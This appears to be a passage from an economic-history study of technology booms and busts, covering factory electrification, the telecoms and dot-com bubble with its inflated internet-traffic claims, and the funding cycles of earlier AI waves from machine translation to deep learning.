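The economist Paul David used the history of factory electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised American productivity by 1990. David and Wright extended the comparison, judging that the American economy in the late 1980s had adopted computers about as far as factories had adopted electricity at the start of the twentieth century. On that timetable, it was too early to expect a productivity surge. But they warned that the comparison could not show that a surge would come or how quickly computers would spread. American productivity growth did speed up in the late 1990s, but slowed again after about 2004.

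Other economic historians doubt that the two cases match. Nicholas Crafts calculated that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995. If so, there was little delay to explain, and economists had expected too much too soon. Robert Gordon argued that electricity and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed life far more than computers did, which would make a similar surge from computers unlikely. Alexander Field finds that productivity across the whole American economy grew especially fast in the 1930s, partly because of better roads and more industrial research. His findings are consistent with the 1920s surge in manufacturing, but they make factory motors a smaller part of the country's progress.

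Crafts and Gordon draw opposite conclusions about how soon computers paid off and how much they could contribute, so their criticisms don't support a single revised timetable. Two cases would also be too few to establish how long a lag lasts. In Britain, which adopted electricity later but could copy American methods, factories caught up within about two decades.

### What investors could have watched

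Daily share prices were a poor guide to how fast electricity would spread. In June 1882 they implied enormous profits from an industry with few customers. By 1932 they had fallen by almost 90%, although most of the power in American factories was electric.

The price of electricity was more informative. In January 1891 the engineer Louis Bell told an audience in Philadelphia that a common charge for running a motor was $6 per horsepower per month, or about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, five horsepower cost a small workshop less per day than the wage of the man who tended its steam engine. Large factories could still run their own engines more cheaply. Readers of the trade press could therefore have predicted that small users would switch first, and that large ones would follow if the price fell. Utilities' prices did fall substantially in real terms after 1914–17, and electricity's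 share passed half by 1919.

A power station's profits also depended on how evenly customers used it. A station that supplied only lighting stood nearly idle in the daytime, but its owners still had to pay for all its machinery. In an invented example, a 1,000-kilowatt station costs $43,800 a year to own, plus one cent of fuel per kilowatt-hour. The load factor is the station's average output as a percentage of its full capacity.

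| Load factor | Kilowatt-hours sold in a year | Cost of owning the station, per kilowatt-hour | Total cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 876,000 | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| 25% | 2,190,000 | 2 cents | 3 cents |

The second station can halve its price and still cover its costs. For this reason, Edison's company encouraged customers to install motors in the 1880s, expecting factories to use power in the daytime and homes in the evening. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free. A utility's managers could calculate the load factor from their own records, but shareholders could do so only if the company published its output and capacity.

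Outsiders could use new connections as a rougher measure. The magazine *Electrical World* covered early sales of the engineer Frank Sprague's motors, and 250 of them were running in American cities by late 1886. The number was tiny, but the customers were printers and clothing makers with practical reasons for wanting steady power. National totals came only from the census, which was taken years apart.

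All three measures describe demand for electricity. To avoid losses, a buyer of holding-company shares in 1929 also needed to know how much the holding company and the utilities it controlled had borrowed.

### Could anyone have identified the stage?

Readers of *The Economist* could have recognised a peak in share prices in May 1882, a few weeks before Hammond's shares reached their highest price. After the crash, someone using Gartner's curve would have correctly predicted a recovery, but a shareholder who waited for it would usually have held shares in a company in liquidation. Electricity was also at different stages in different countries, since British investors were refusing to fund electrical companies in the mid-1880s while Americans were installing their first practical factory motors.

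Electricity's share of factory power was just under 5% in 1899, which fits Gartner's slope of enlightenment. At its average rate of growth, it would have passed 30%, where the "plateau of productivity" begins, around 1911. By these figures, electricity reached the plateau about eight years before the productivity surge began. The comparison is rough, since Gartner's thresholds are based on users and Devine's tables on horsepower. American factories also reached the slope without any visible slump in their use of electricity.

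By 1929, 78% of factory power was electric, so Gartner's model predicted nothing further, but the utility crash was still to come. Perez's sequence dates the crash better. Based on the intervals in her earlier revolutions, the revolution that began in 1908 should have had a crash between 1923 and 1930. But she places electricity in the revolution before that, whose golden age ended before the First World War. An investor who applied her scheme to electricity alone would have thought the dangerous years for utility shares were long past.

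## The internet and telecoms: claimed traffic against measured traffic

Dot-coms and telecoms companies collapsed after American technology shares peaked on 10 March 2000. Dot-coms sold goods, services or advertising online, and many ran out of cash before they made a profit. Telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable for far more internet traffic than existed. *Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) puts real investment at $10 billion to $20 billion for American dot-coms and about $150 billion for American telecoms.

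### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Until the end of 1994 the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the main American internet backbone, the long-distance network that joins local ones. Public figures show that it carried 16.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994. Private companies then took over, and most kept their traffic figures private. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, notes that reliable growth figures took about five years to emerge.

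Traffic did explode for a short time, as web browsers and flat monthly charges brought in the general public. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that American backbones were carrying about 1,500 terabytes a month by December 1996, roughly 90 times as much as two years earlier. Both Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko, who later wrote the railway histories, were then researchers at the telephone company AT&T.

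The best-known growth figure, that traffic was doubling every 100 days, came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom that owned the world's largest internet backbone. In 1997 a paper from the software company Inktomi cited it as an estimate by Michael O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal investigation, found that the US Commerce Department repeated the figure as fact in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source. In September 2000 Kevin Boyne, UUNet's chief operating officer, still told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

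The original claim may have been misunderstood. Odlyzko (2010), in a message to a mailing list of network operators, concluded that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another WorldCom executive, were mostly describing the capacity of UUNet's own network. The press and the public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. At a 1998 conference, an industry insider asked Sidgmore about traffic and he answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference. But Boyne spoke of usage, and people familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone on purpose.

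### Four years at each growth rate

Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that from 1997 internet traffic went back to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s. The table below starts from their figure for December 1996 and compares growth at that rate with the claimed doubling every 100 days. The claimed rate means 3.65 doublings a year, which multiplies traffic by about 12.6 each year.

| Terabytes a month, December | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate |
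|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 240,000 | 6,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 12,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 24,000 | 20,000–35,000 |

After four years the claimed figure is about 1,500 times the other figure. It is also impossible, because 37 million terabytes a month, shared among about 150 million American users, comes to some 760,000 bits per second for each user, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry 28,000 bits per second at best, and they were online for less than an hour a day. Odlyzko published a similar calculation in *Internet growth* in November 2000.

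Coffman and Odlyzko's ranges are wide because few companies released data, but other estimates are far closer to theirs than to UUNet's. CAIDA put the doubling time at 12 to 18 months for the rest of the 1990s. An engineer who replied to Odlyzko's later query, *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, recalled doubling times of 9 to 14 months at the largest networks. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year, which would have multiplied it by 81 in four years, compared with about 25,000 at UUNet's claimed rate.

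Traffic did not always grow to fill new capacity, although some investors believed it would. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always fills up. A few weeks later Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled its link to the United States and announced that use of the new capacity had been brisk. Coffman and Odlyzko checked JANET's public daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The link had been almost 60% full on working days before the upgrade and was about a third full afterwards.

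### Who knew the real rate

Coffman and Odlyzko first published their estimate on 5 October 1998 in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, using data to the end of 1997. They also forecast that data traffic in the United States would overtake voice calls around 2002. At the end of 2000, voice calls took up 53,000 terabytes a month and were growing by about 10% a year. By the end of 2002, the internet was carrying about 100,000 terabytes a month, so the forecast was right.

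Engineers at the large networks had also worked out by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see the traffic their networks exchanged with UUNet's, and suppliers told them about equipment deliveries. Odlyzko's summary of their replies explains why they said nothing in public. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that a correction would make the company look as if it was losing customers. The claim was also useful in arguments over budgets, because nobody examined an expansion plan closely if traffic was expected to grow tenfold.

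AT&T's internet unit told customers until the end of 2000 that internet traffic was growing tenfold each year, two years after two AT&T researchers had published the real figure. When Odlyzko showed the unit's staff the evidence, many seemed disappointed, even though it meant that AT&T, whose own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, was gaining market share rather than losing it. The claim that AT&T was falling behind had helped the unit get money from head office.

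O'Dell's own figures implied that the network was being overbuilt. In an earlier message to the same list, Odlyzko (2010) cites an email from late 2000 in which O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates, the share of the network in use falls by three-quarters every year. Some spare capacity is sensible because it gives users faster responses, but no company could find customers for a network whose capacity quadrupled relative to its traffic every year.

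### Fibre laid and fibre used

Capital spending by publicly traded American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Worldwide, companies spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre in two years, according to the 2001 Deseret News article *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

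The potential capacity of American long-distance fibre grew much faster than its length, because engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each with its own signal. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001 the length grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand grew a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500 times, while demand grew about four times.

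The rise is fourfold, even though internet traffic was doubling every year, because the internet was only a tenth of the long-distance network in 1997 and the rest was growing more slowly. The table applies the shares and growth rates that Coffman and Odlyzko published in 1998.

| Network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
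| Companies' private lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **399** |

Anyone who read the paper in 1998 could have made this calculation. If the internet had grown 25,000-fold instead, the total would have been about 250,000, which is 2,500 times the 1997 network. Even a 500-fold increase in capacity would then have been too small. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, used this reasoning in late 2000 when he told financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

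In 2001 about 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to Deseret News. In September 2002 Dreazen reported an estimate of 2.7% for the United States by the research firm TeleGeography. Telecoms companies replied that "dark" fibre, which has no lasers attached, was not a real surplus. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) cites a study by the consultants TeleChoice that found 63% of the routes between major American cities were at or near capacity. Both findings can be true, because TeleGeography counted every buried strand and TeleChoice looked at the equipment already running. Companies also had good reason to bury spare strands, since digging a trench twice costs far more than laying extra fibre the first time.

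Prices are a better test of the two claims, because a shortage would have raised them. They fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years before Dreazen's article. A company whose traffic doubles while its price falls by 65% earns 30% less (2 × 0.35 = 0.7). Long contracts delayed the effect, but it was clear in new ones. The phone company IDT said the price of one type of ten-year line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

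Traffic was a poor guide to revenue even before the crash. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that American internet connections brought in less than $25 billion in 2000. Mobile phones brought in about $49 billion while carrying less than a tenth as much data. Railway investors in the 1840s made a similar mistake by counting passengers instead of fares.

Most of the American long-distance data companies filed for bankruptcy protection. The failures included 360networks, XO, Global Crossing and, in July 2002, WorldCom, which had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. Level 3 survived, although its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Noam (2006) estimates that the telecoms industry worldwide lost $4 trillion in share value and had built up more than $1 trillion of debt.

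The boom and bust had other causes besides the false growth rate. Odlyzko notes that Global Crossing claimed only that traffic was doubling about once a year, and it still failed. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, so a company could be right about total traffic but wrong about its own share. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the episode makes sense only in light of new regulations and technology, which made forecasts highly uncertain. Doms likewise gives a 1996 change in telecoms law as one reason for the spending.

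### Lending by equipment makers

Equipment makers kept the boom going by lending customers the money to buy their products. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* (2001) describes how Lucent, then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to lend $2 billion to the wireless company Winstar, and Cisco another $500 million. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 and sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken the agreement. Lucent denied any wrongdoing.

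Such a loan lets a supplier report a profit on a sale to a customer who may not pay. Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making a network, sells it for $100 million and lends the buyer the full price (invented figures). It reports a $40 million profit that year, although it has received no money. When the phone company NETtel failed owing money on a $150 million credit line from the equipment maker Nortel, the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, or 14 cents per dollar of credit. At that rate, the supplier in the example would recover $14 million, and its $40 million profit would become a $46 million loss.

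Outsiders could see roughly how much a supplier had committed to customers, but it was much harder to find out how much of its revenue depended on loans. Lucent's annual report, quoted in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, put its total commitments at about $6.7 billion on 30 September 2000. Press figures ranged from eWeek's $5.7 billion to the $8.1 billion in Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. Cecelia Ricci, a finance professor who studied supplier lending, told eWeek that Cisco's investors did not know that 30% of its revenue depended on loans.

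Lazonick and March report in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* that Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in the 1999 financial year to $8.8 billion in 2006, partly because it had split off some businesses. A company without supplier loans could still fail. XO told eWeek in April 2001 that it had no such loans and had enough money to last into the second half of 2002, but Dreazen's list of failed companies in September 2002 included XO.

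### Dot-coms and the arithmetic of eToys

Dot-coms could attract customers, but few could serve them at a profit. A typical one sold stakes to venture capitalists and later sold shares to the public, then spent the money on advertising and low prices to try to outgrow its rivals. Doms reports that venture capital investment outside health care rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000.

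The key figure was cash burn, the amount by which a company's spending exceeds its income each month. A hypothetical dot-com with $120 million in the bank and a burn of $10 million a month has a year to become profitable or find new money. Shareholders could calculate this from quarterly accounts. On 20 March 2000 the financial weekly Barron's published the results for 207 internet companies and warned that at least 51 would run out of cash within twelve months. Companies could postpone that date by selling more shares, but only until share prices fell.

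*Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of technology booms, uses the online toy shop eToys as its main example. At $86 a share, eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading toy retailer. eToys had revenue of $30 million in 1999, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch, while Toys "R" Us made a profit of $376 million.

These figures are enough to work out how large eToys had to become.

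| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Profit that would justify a value 35% above Toys "R" Us | $508 million |
| Revenue needed at a 6.2% profit margin, Goldfarb and Kirsch's figure for Toys "R" Us | $8.2 billion |
| Revenue in 1999 | $30 million |
| Growth needed | about 270 times |

The 1999 revenue figure may leave out that year's Christmas season, when toy shops earn much of their revenue. Even if eToys was five times as large, it had to grow more than fiftyfold. Toby Lenk, its chief executive, claimed that revenue was rising 40% a month, and at that rate the company would have grown 270-fold in about 17 months. Buyers of eToys shares, like investors in fibre, had to believe that a burst of early growth would continue.

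Lenk told reporters that eToys was deliberately losing money fast to build its brand. Its shares fell to $6.25 by November 2000 and later to nine cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

Goldfarb and Kirsch also cite an index of 400 dot-com shares, which rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000 and then lost 80% of its value in nine months. At the end of 2000 it was still at twice its starting level. The Nasdaq index, which includes many larger technology companies, fell 77% from its peak by September 2002. Adjusted for inflation, it did not regain that peak until January 2018.

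Dot-coms did far less damage to the wider economy than telecoms. Doms estimates that they accounted for between 7.5% and 13% of the fall in American business spending on information technology between 2000 and 2002. Telecoms companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in 2001. Both estimates rest on assumptions about how much each group spent on equipment, but the gap is so wide that large errors would not close it.

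### What kept growing through the crash

Three US figures show how people used the internet while the companies were failing. They come, in order, from Pew surveys, the Census Bureau and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body.

| | 2000 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults online | About half | About three-fifths | About two-thirds |
| Online retail sales | About $28 billion | About $45 billion | About $90 billion |
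| Online advertising | $8.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.5 billion |

Traffic kept roughly doubling until at least the end of 2002. According to Odlyzko, total telecoms service revenue also rose during the crash because mobile phones were booming, even though long-distance companies shrank.

Gartner's 1999 chart showed e-business heading for a trough, and share prices and press coverage then collapsed. Among the measures of use, only advertising had a trough, falling by about a quarter in two years and passing its old level in 2004. Part of that fall came directly from the failure of the dot-coms, which had bought much of the advertising. The number of people using the internet did not fall in any year, nor did the number shopping on it.

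The crash also did not show that other businesses had wasted their money on computers. American output per hour grew by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2003, up from 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995. After the end of 2000 it grew by more than 4% a year. Doms takes this as evidence against general overinvestment, but accepts that telecoms companies and dot-coms had overspent.

Before March 2000, investors had only some of these figures, including surveys of internet users, yearly advertising totals, and Coffman and Odlyzko's first traffic estimate. The Census Bureau released its first figure for online retail sales, $5.3 billion for the last quarter of 1999, on 2 March 2000, eight days before the Nasdaq peaked. This was less than 1% of all retail sales, and nobody could calculate a growth rate from a single figure. The share of fibre in use became news only after the crash had begun.

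### Were the warnings clear only afterwards?

Sceptics had called technology shares a bubble for years while prices kept rising, so citing the few who happened to be right in 2000 could be cherry-picking. The October 1998 paper is the best answer to that objection because it used evidence to correct a specific number 17 months before the peak.

Coffman and Odlyzko's paper showed that the industry was planning for traffic that did not exist, but not when other investors would notice. Karpf, in a draft chapter on the magazine WIRED, recounts that the magazine's index of forty "new economy" companies rose 81% in the year after the index launched in June 1998. The index included older companies such as Disney and Wal-Mart, so it was not a pure measure of internet shares. Anyone who had sold a similar collection of shares after reading the paper would have missed large gains and might well have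 given up before the market peaked in March 2000.

In November 2000 Odlyzko wrote that the traffic claim had helped to inflate a "current bubble in optical networking stocks". At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal ran two stories about a fibre glut. Brown dismissed them as superficial in a trade magazine article, *WSJ fiber stories off the mark*. The warnings came too late to help most shareholders, but builders and lenders could still have acted on them. Telecoms companies went on to spend roughly $90 billion in 2001, and WorldCom did not file for bankruptcy until 20 months after Odlyzko's article.

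Ricci said that in 2000 she needed only about three hours with Winstar's accounts to decide that it had no chance of survival. But eWeek published this after Winstar had gone bankrupt, so it is a recollection and can't be scored as a forecast.

Public data and simple arithmetic could have disproved the traffic claim at the time, whereas Goldfarb and Kirsch argue that nobody in the late 1990s could know which online businesses would make money. Amazon also put growth before profit, and it survived. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased against their users, but Google later made its fortune by selling advertising beside search results.

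## Earlier waves of AI: who was paying, and for what

The internet kept growing while its companies failed because millions of people were already paying to use it. For most of AI's history, far fewer people were paying, and many of them were government officials. The field took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation supported with $7,500. Enthusiasm has since come in three waves, for machine translation and general problem solving until the mid-1970s, for expert systems in the 1980s, and for deep learning from 2012. People call the slumps after the first two waves "AI winters".

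### Machine translation and the price of a thousand words

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into readable English. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they spent nearly $20 million on machine translation over about ten years. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, the committee set up to advise those agencies, lists $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA.

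The committee compared machine translation with the other ways the government bought translations.

| Translation from Russian | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force computer, with people correcting its output | $36 |
| Contract translators | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government bureau using freelancers | $16 |

The bureau charged by the English word and the others by the Russian word. English translations usually run longer than the Russian, but even at one and a half English words for each Russian one, the bureau would have charged only $24.

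The machine's translations were also worse than human ones. People reading its uncorrected physics translations were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people reading human translations. With corrected versions, readers were still 11% slower and scored 13% lower. In the committee's test, correcting the machine's output took as long as translating from scratch.

ALPAC pointed out that the research had cost more than the government spent on translation in a year, about $13 million. That comparison proves little, since a machine that replaced the translators would have repaid the research in under two years. The prices and reading tests are much stronger evidence.

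The sentences translated in the 1954 demonstration were easier to read than the output ten years later, because the researchers had chosen simple text. Officials who saw only the demonstration could not have known how the system would handle a scientific article. By 1962 the Georgetown team knew, because people had to correct the output, which cost more than ordinary translation.

A more modest use of computers worked better. The West German armed forces had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial, translators took 66% longer on average without the glossary and made a third fewer errors with it. The service began in 1965.

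The committee's chairman recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into language and computers. But most of the funded research on language processing was for full-scale translation, as Hutchins (1996) points out, so the committee's criticism affected nearly the whole field. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that the report effectively ended most research funding for the next decade.

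Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, made the best forecast in the committee's report. He expected fully automatic translation to become possible one day, and then economical because computers were improving so fast, but thought it was "anybody's guess" when. He was right about the outcome, but without a date, an agency could not have used his forecast to set a budget.

### The Lighthill report and the cuts at DARPA

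Researchers also tried to build programs that could solve problems of any kind. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran their General Problem Solver in 1957, with money mainly from the US Air Force and Navy. In 1960 Simon forecast that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be able to do any job in an organisation, but by 1985 they still could not.

The main obstacle was combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, for example, looking two steps ahead means checking 100 sequences, and ten steps ahead means checking 10 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further.

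In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on this problem. He wrote it for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's academic research. He approved of automating particular tasks and using computers to study the brain, but saw little reason to fund the general-purpose robots that were supposed to link the two.

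Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses his papers to show that the council had steered him beforehand. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. An introduction to the archived report says British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade.

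Lighthill was a good judge of what worked in 1973, but he predicted poorly what would work later. He thought that reading handwritten characters was "completely out of reach" and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", but products did both before the end of the century.

In the United States, most of the money came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969 Congress restricted the department to research with a direct military use, and AI laboratories then had to promise more specific results. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, then cancelled a planned second five-year phase. One system may have exceeded the original targets, but researchers and managers had not fully agreed beforehand how to test it, so they disagreed about whether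 the programme had succeeded.

The depth of this trough depends on the measure. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. But its funding for the three leading universities did not "even diminish much", according to the National Research Council. Haigh found that the main American society for AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years. Membership reflects interest rather than funding, so both accounts can be partly right. Machine translation and British AI plainly slumped, but American AI as a whole probably did not.

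### Expert systems and the cost of keeping them current

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules to a narrow problem. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, turned the answers into "if this, then that" rules, tested them and corrected the mistakes. Companies hoped to replace scarce, expensive staff. One founder recalled that a new expert-systems company seemed to start every week.

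Almost every textbook cited XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital. Customers ordered Digital's computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON worked out which parts fitted together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and saved $25 million a year. Digital claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, but only Digital could have checked either savings figure.

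By 1989 Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), the total was $5.9 million, and even the lower estimate of the savings would have covered that four times over. The savings grew with the number of orders, but the upkeep depended on how many rules there were and how often they changed. A company with a tenth of Digital's orders but as many different products would have saved only $2.5 million a year, needed about as many rules and maintainers, and lost $3.4 million a year.

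Specialists could have known this before the industry collapsed. Digital's account, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, cites a July 1987 conference paper on the problems of maintaining XCON's very large set of rules. Buyers who relied on textbooks and magazines mostly read about the savings.

Relational databases, which store records in linked tables, grew out of university and company laboratories in the same years as expert systems, and start-ups sold them to the same kinds of customer. Haigh explains that most companies could not build the skills needed to use expert systems well, while the database companies thrived and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. One database product could also serve any department that kept records, but every expert system needed its own rules.

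Estimates of the industry's size are poor. The National Research Council cites a 1997 review that put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, about 70% of all commercial AI, which implies about $360 million for the whole industry. Popular histories describe a billion-dollar AI industry in the late 1980s. It is unclear whether either figure includes computers and consulting as well as software, so the difference between them does not show how far sales fell.

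### One agency, one rival and a cheaper computer

Government money paid for much of this wave too. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had founded three expert-systems companies, campaigned successfully to have it seen as a threat to the American economy. Britain responded with the Alvey programme and Europe with ESPRIT. Japan ended its project in the early 1990s without the commercial success that other governments had feared. Those governments had been paying to keep up with a rival, so their spending is weak evidence of whether the systems were useful.

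In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme, on which it planned to spend $1 billion over ten years. The table uses the National Research Council's figures for federal spending on AI research.

| $ million | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All federal agencies | 106 | 252 | 274 |
| DARPA | 78 | 179 | 187 |
| **DARPA's share** | **73%** | **71%** | **68%** |

A single agency's decision could therefore affect most of the federal money. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the programme's best-known project, a self-driving land vehicle, and DARPA's managers later moved their computing money to other problems, such as weather modelling. The federal total still rose in 1988, so it was no use as a warning, and the breakdown appeared in a 1992 study, too late to help anyone at the time.

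Strategic Computing also supported the market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, studied why AI companies of the 1980s succeeded or failed, including the two main makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved quickly and soon undermined the specialised machines.

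A small maker of Lisp machines could lose its speed advantage within a few years. As an invented example, if a Lisp machine ran Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and ordinary workstations doubled in speed every two years, they would catch up in four years. To stay ahead, the small maker would have to pay for a new processor, while the makers of ordinary workstations could spread their design costs over far more customers.

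Expert-system software could move to the cheaper computers that displaced specialised machines. By 1992 buyers could choose among 29 packages for IBM-compatible personal computers and 11 for the Macintosh.

Drew McDermott of Yale described the collapse in advance. In 1984 he asked an AI conference to imagine that within five years the self-driving vehicles had failed, Japan had given up and every start-up had closed. He called this a worst case and thought it unlikely, so it doesn't count as a forecast, but it shows that insiders could see which few sponsors the boom depended on.

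### Deep learning, which had no comparable collapse

The methods behind the third wave developed during the slump, often under other names. From the 1970s an IBM group tried to recognise speech by calculating which words were likely to follow one another. It trained its program on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up to defend itself against antitrust cases. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that IBM did not regard this work as AI. DARPA had funded a related method at Carnegie Mellon through its cancelled speech programme, and that method led to the dictation software Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997.

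Sales of such software also show how unreliable trade forecasts can be. Analysts expected a $4 billion market for voice recognition by 2001. Dragon and IBM together sold just over 75,000 copies of their new programs in the second half of 1997. At a hypothetical price of $150 a copy, those sales would come to about $11 million. The forecast covered more than dictation, but it still assumed enormous growth within four years.

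Neural networks learn by adjusting many numerical weights to fit examples. The best-known early one was Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a military-funded machine of the late 1950s. A critical book in 1969 helped push neural networks out of mainstream AI, but in 1986 three researchers popularised a way to train networks with several layers. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 NCR built the technology into machines that read cheques. Banks had a repeated, measurable job for these machines and could use them without believing they were intelligent.

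In 2012 three researchers from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a large neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others then hired specialists in deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) and applied it to speech recognition, photo search and translation. These companies paid for the work mostly out of profits from advertising and software, and they could measure the benefit in products that hundreds of millions of people already used.

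Upkeep differed too, because engineers could retrain a network on new examples when language or products changed. Retraining needed data and computing power but no new interviews with experts. Deep learning also benefited from cheap general hardware, since gamers had already paid for much of the chips' development.

Some AI projects disappointed between 2012 and 2022. Self-driving cars arrived much later than their makers had promised, and IBM sold most of the health-data business it had built around its Watson AI system. Investment in private AI companies fell in 2022, when start-ups in general were struggling to raise money. But research, hiring and everyday use did not collapse before ChatGPT appeared that November. Hardly any large listed company depended on deep learning alone, so no share price could have shown a boom or crash in AI by itself. The big users did not report AI revenue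 separately, and published totals for the "AI market" were estimates that varied with what each research firm counted.

### What exactly recovered?

Someone who had applied the hype cycle to machine translation in 1966 would have predicted a recovery. That prediction would have been right about the goal, since computers now translate well, but mostly wrong about the rule-based method that the agencies had paid for. Researchers revived translation in the 1980s with better rules, IBM then applied its statistical methods, and neural networks took over in the 2010s. Anyone who had kept a 1966 system going in the hope of a recovery would have wasted the money.

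Programmers kept using the kind of rules found in expert systems, but in the 1990s they began to call them "business logic". Neural networks did return, as the hype cycle predicts, but more than fifty years passed between the Perceptron and the 2012 contest, while Gartner's analysts allowed at most 20.

Attention to AI was a misleading measure of its commercial use throughout. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In Haigh's data from digitised books, mentions of AI in 2010 were less than a third of their peak and still falling, two years before the image contest. Yet the United States granted about 100 AI-related patents in 1985 and more than 900 in 1996. Looser patent rules account for some of that rise, but companies were clearly still putting the techniques into products.

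Perez's sequence has no separate timetable for AI. Share-price models cannot be applied to the first wave because taxpayers, rather than shareholders, bore nearly all the losses.

### A law of AI winters, or two separate events?

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises*, writes that AI booms "have always been followed by busts". A plausible reason is that early AI, as Haigh points out, depended on a few laboratories, expensive computers and a handful of sponsors, and had little to sell. Researchers therefore had to win funding by promising that a great success was near, and their results later looked like failures by comparison. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, thinks the pattern is general enough to compare the expert-systems boom with the current boom in language models.

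The argument against a general law of boom and slump is that each slump had its own causes. A price comparison ended most American funding for machine translation, and a dispute over one laboratory damaged British AI. Expert systems suffered from high upkeep, cheaper workstations and a change of priorities at DARPA. If the United States had no general AI winter in the 1970s, it provides only one clear example of the law.

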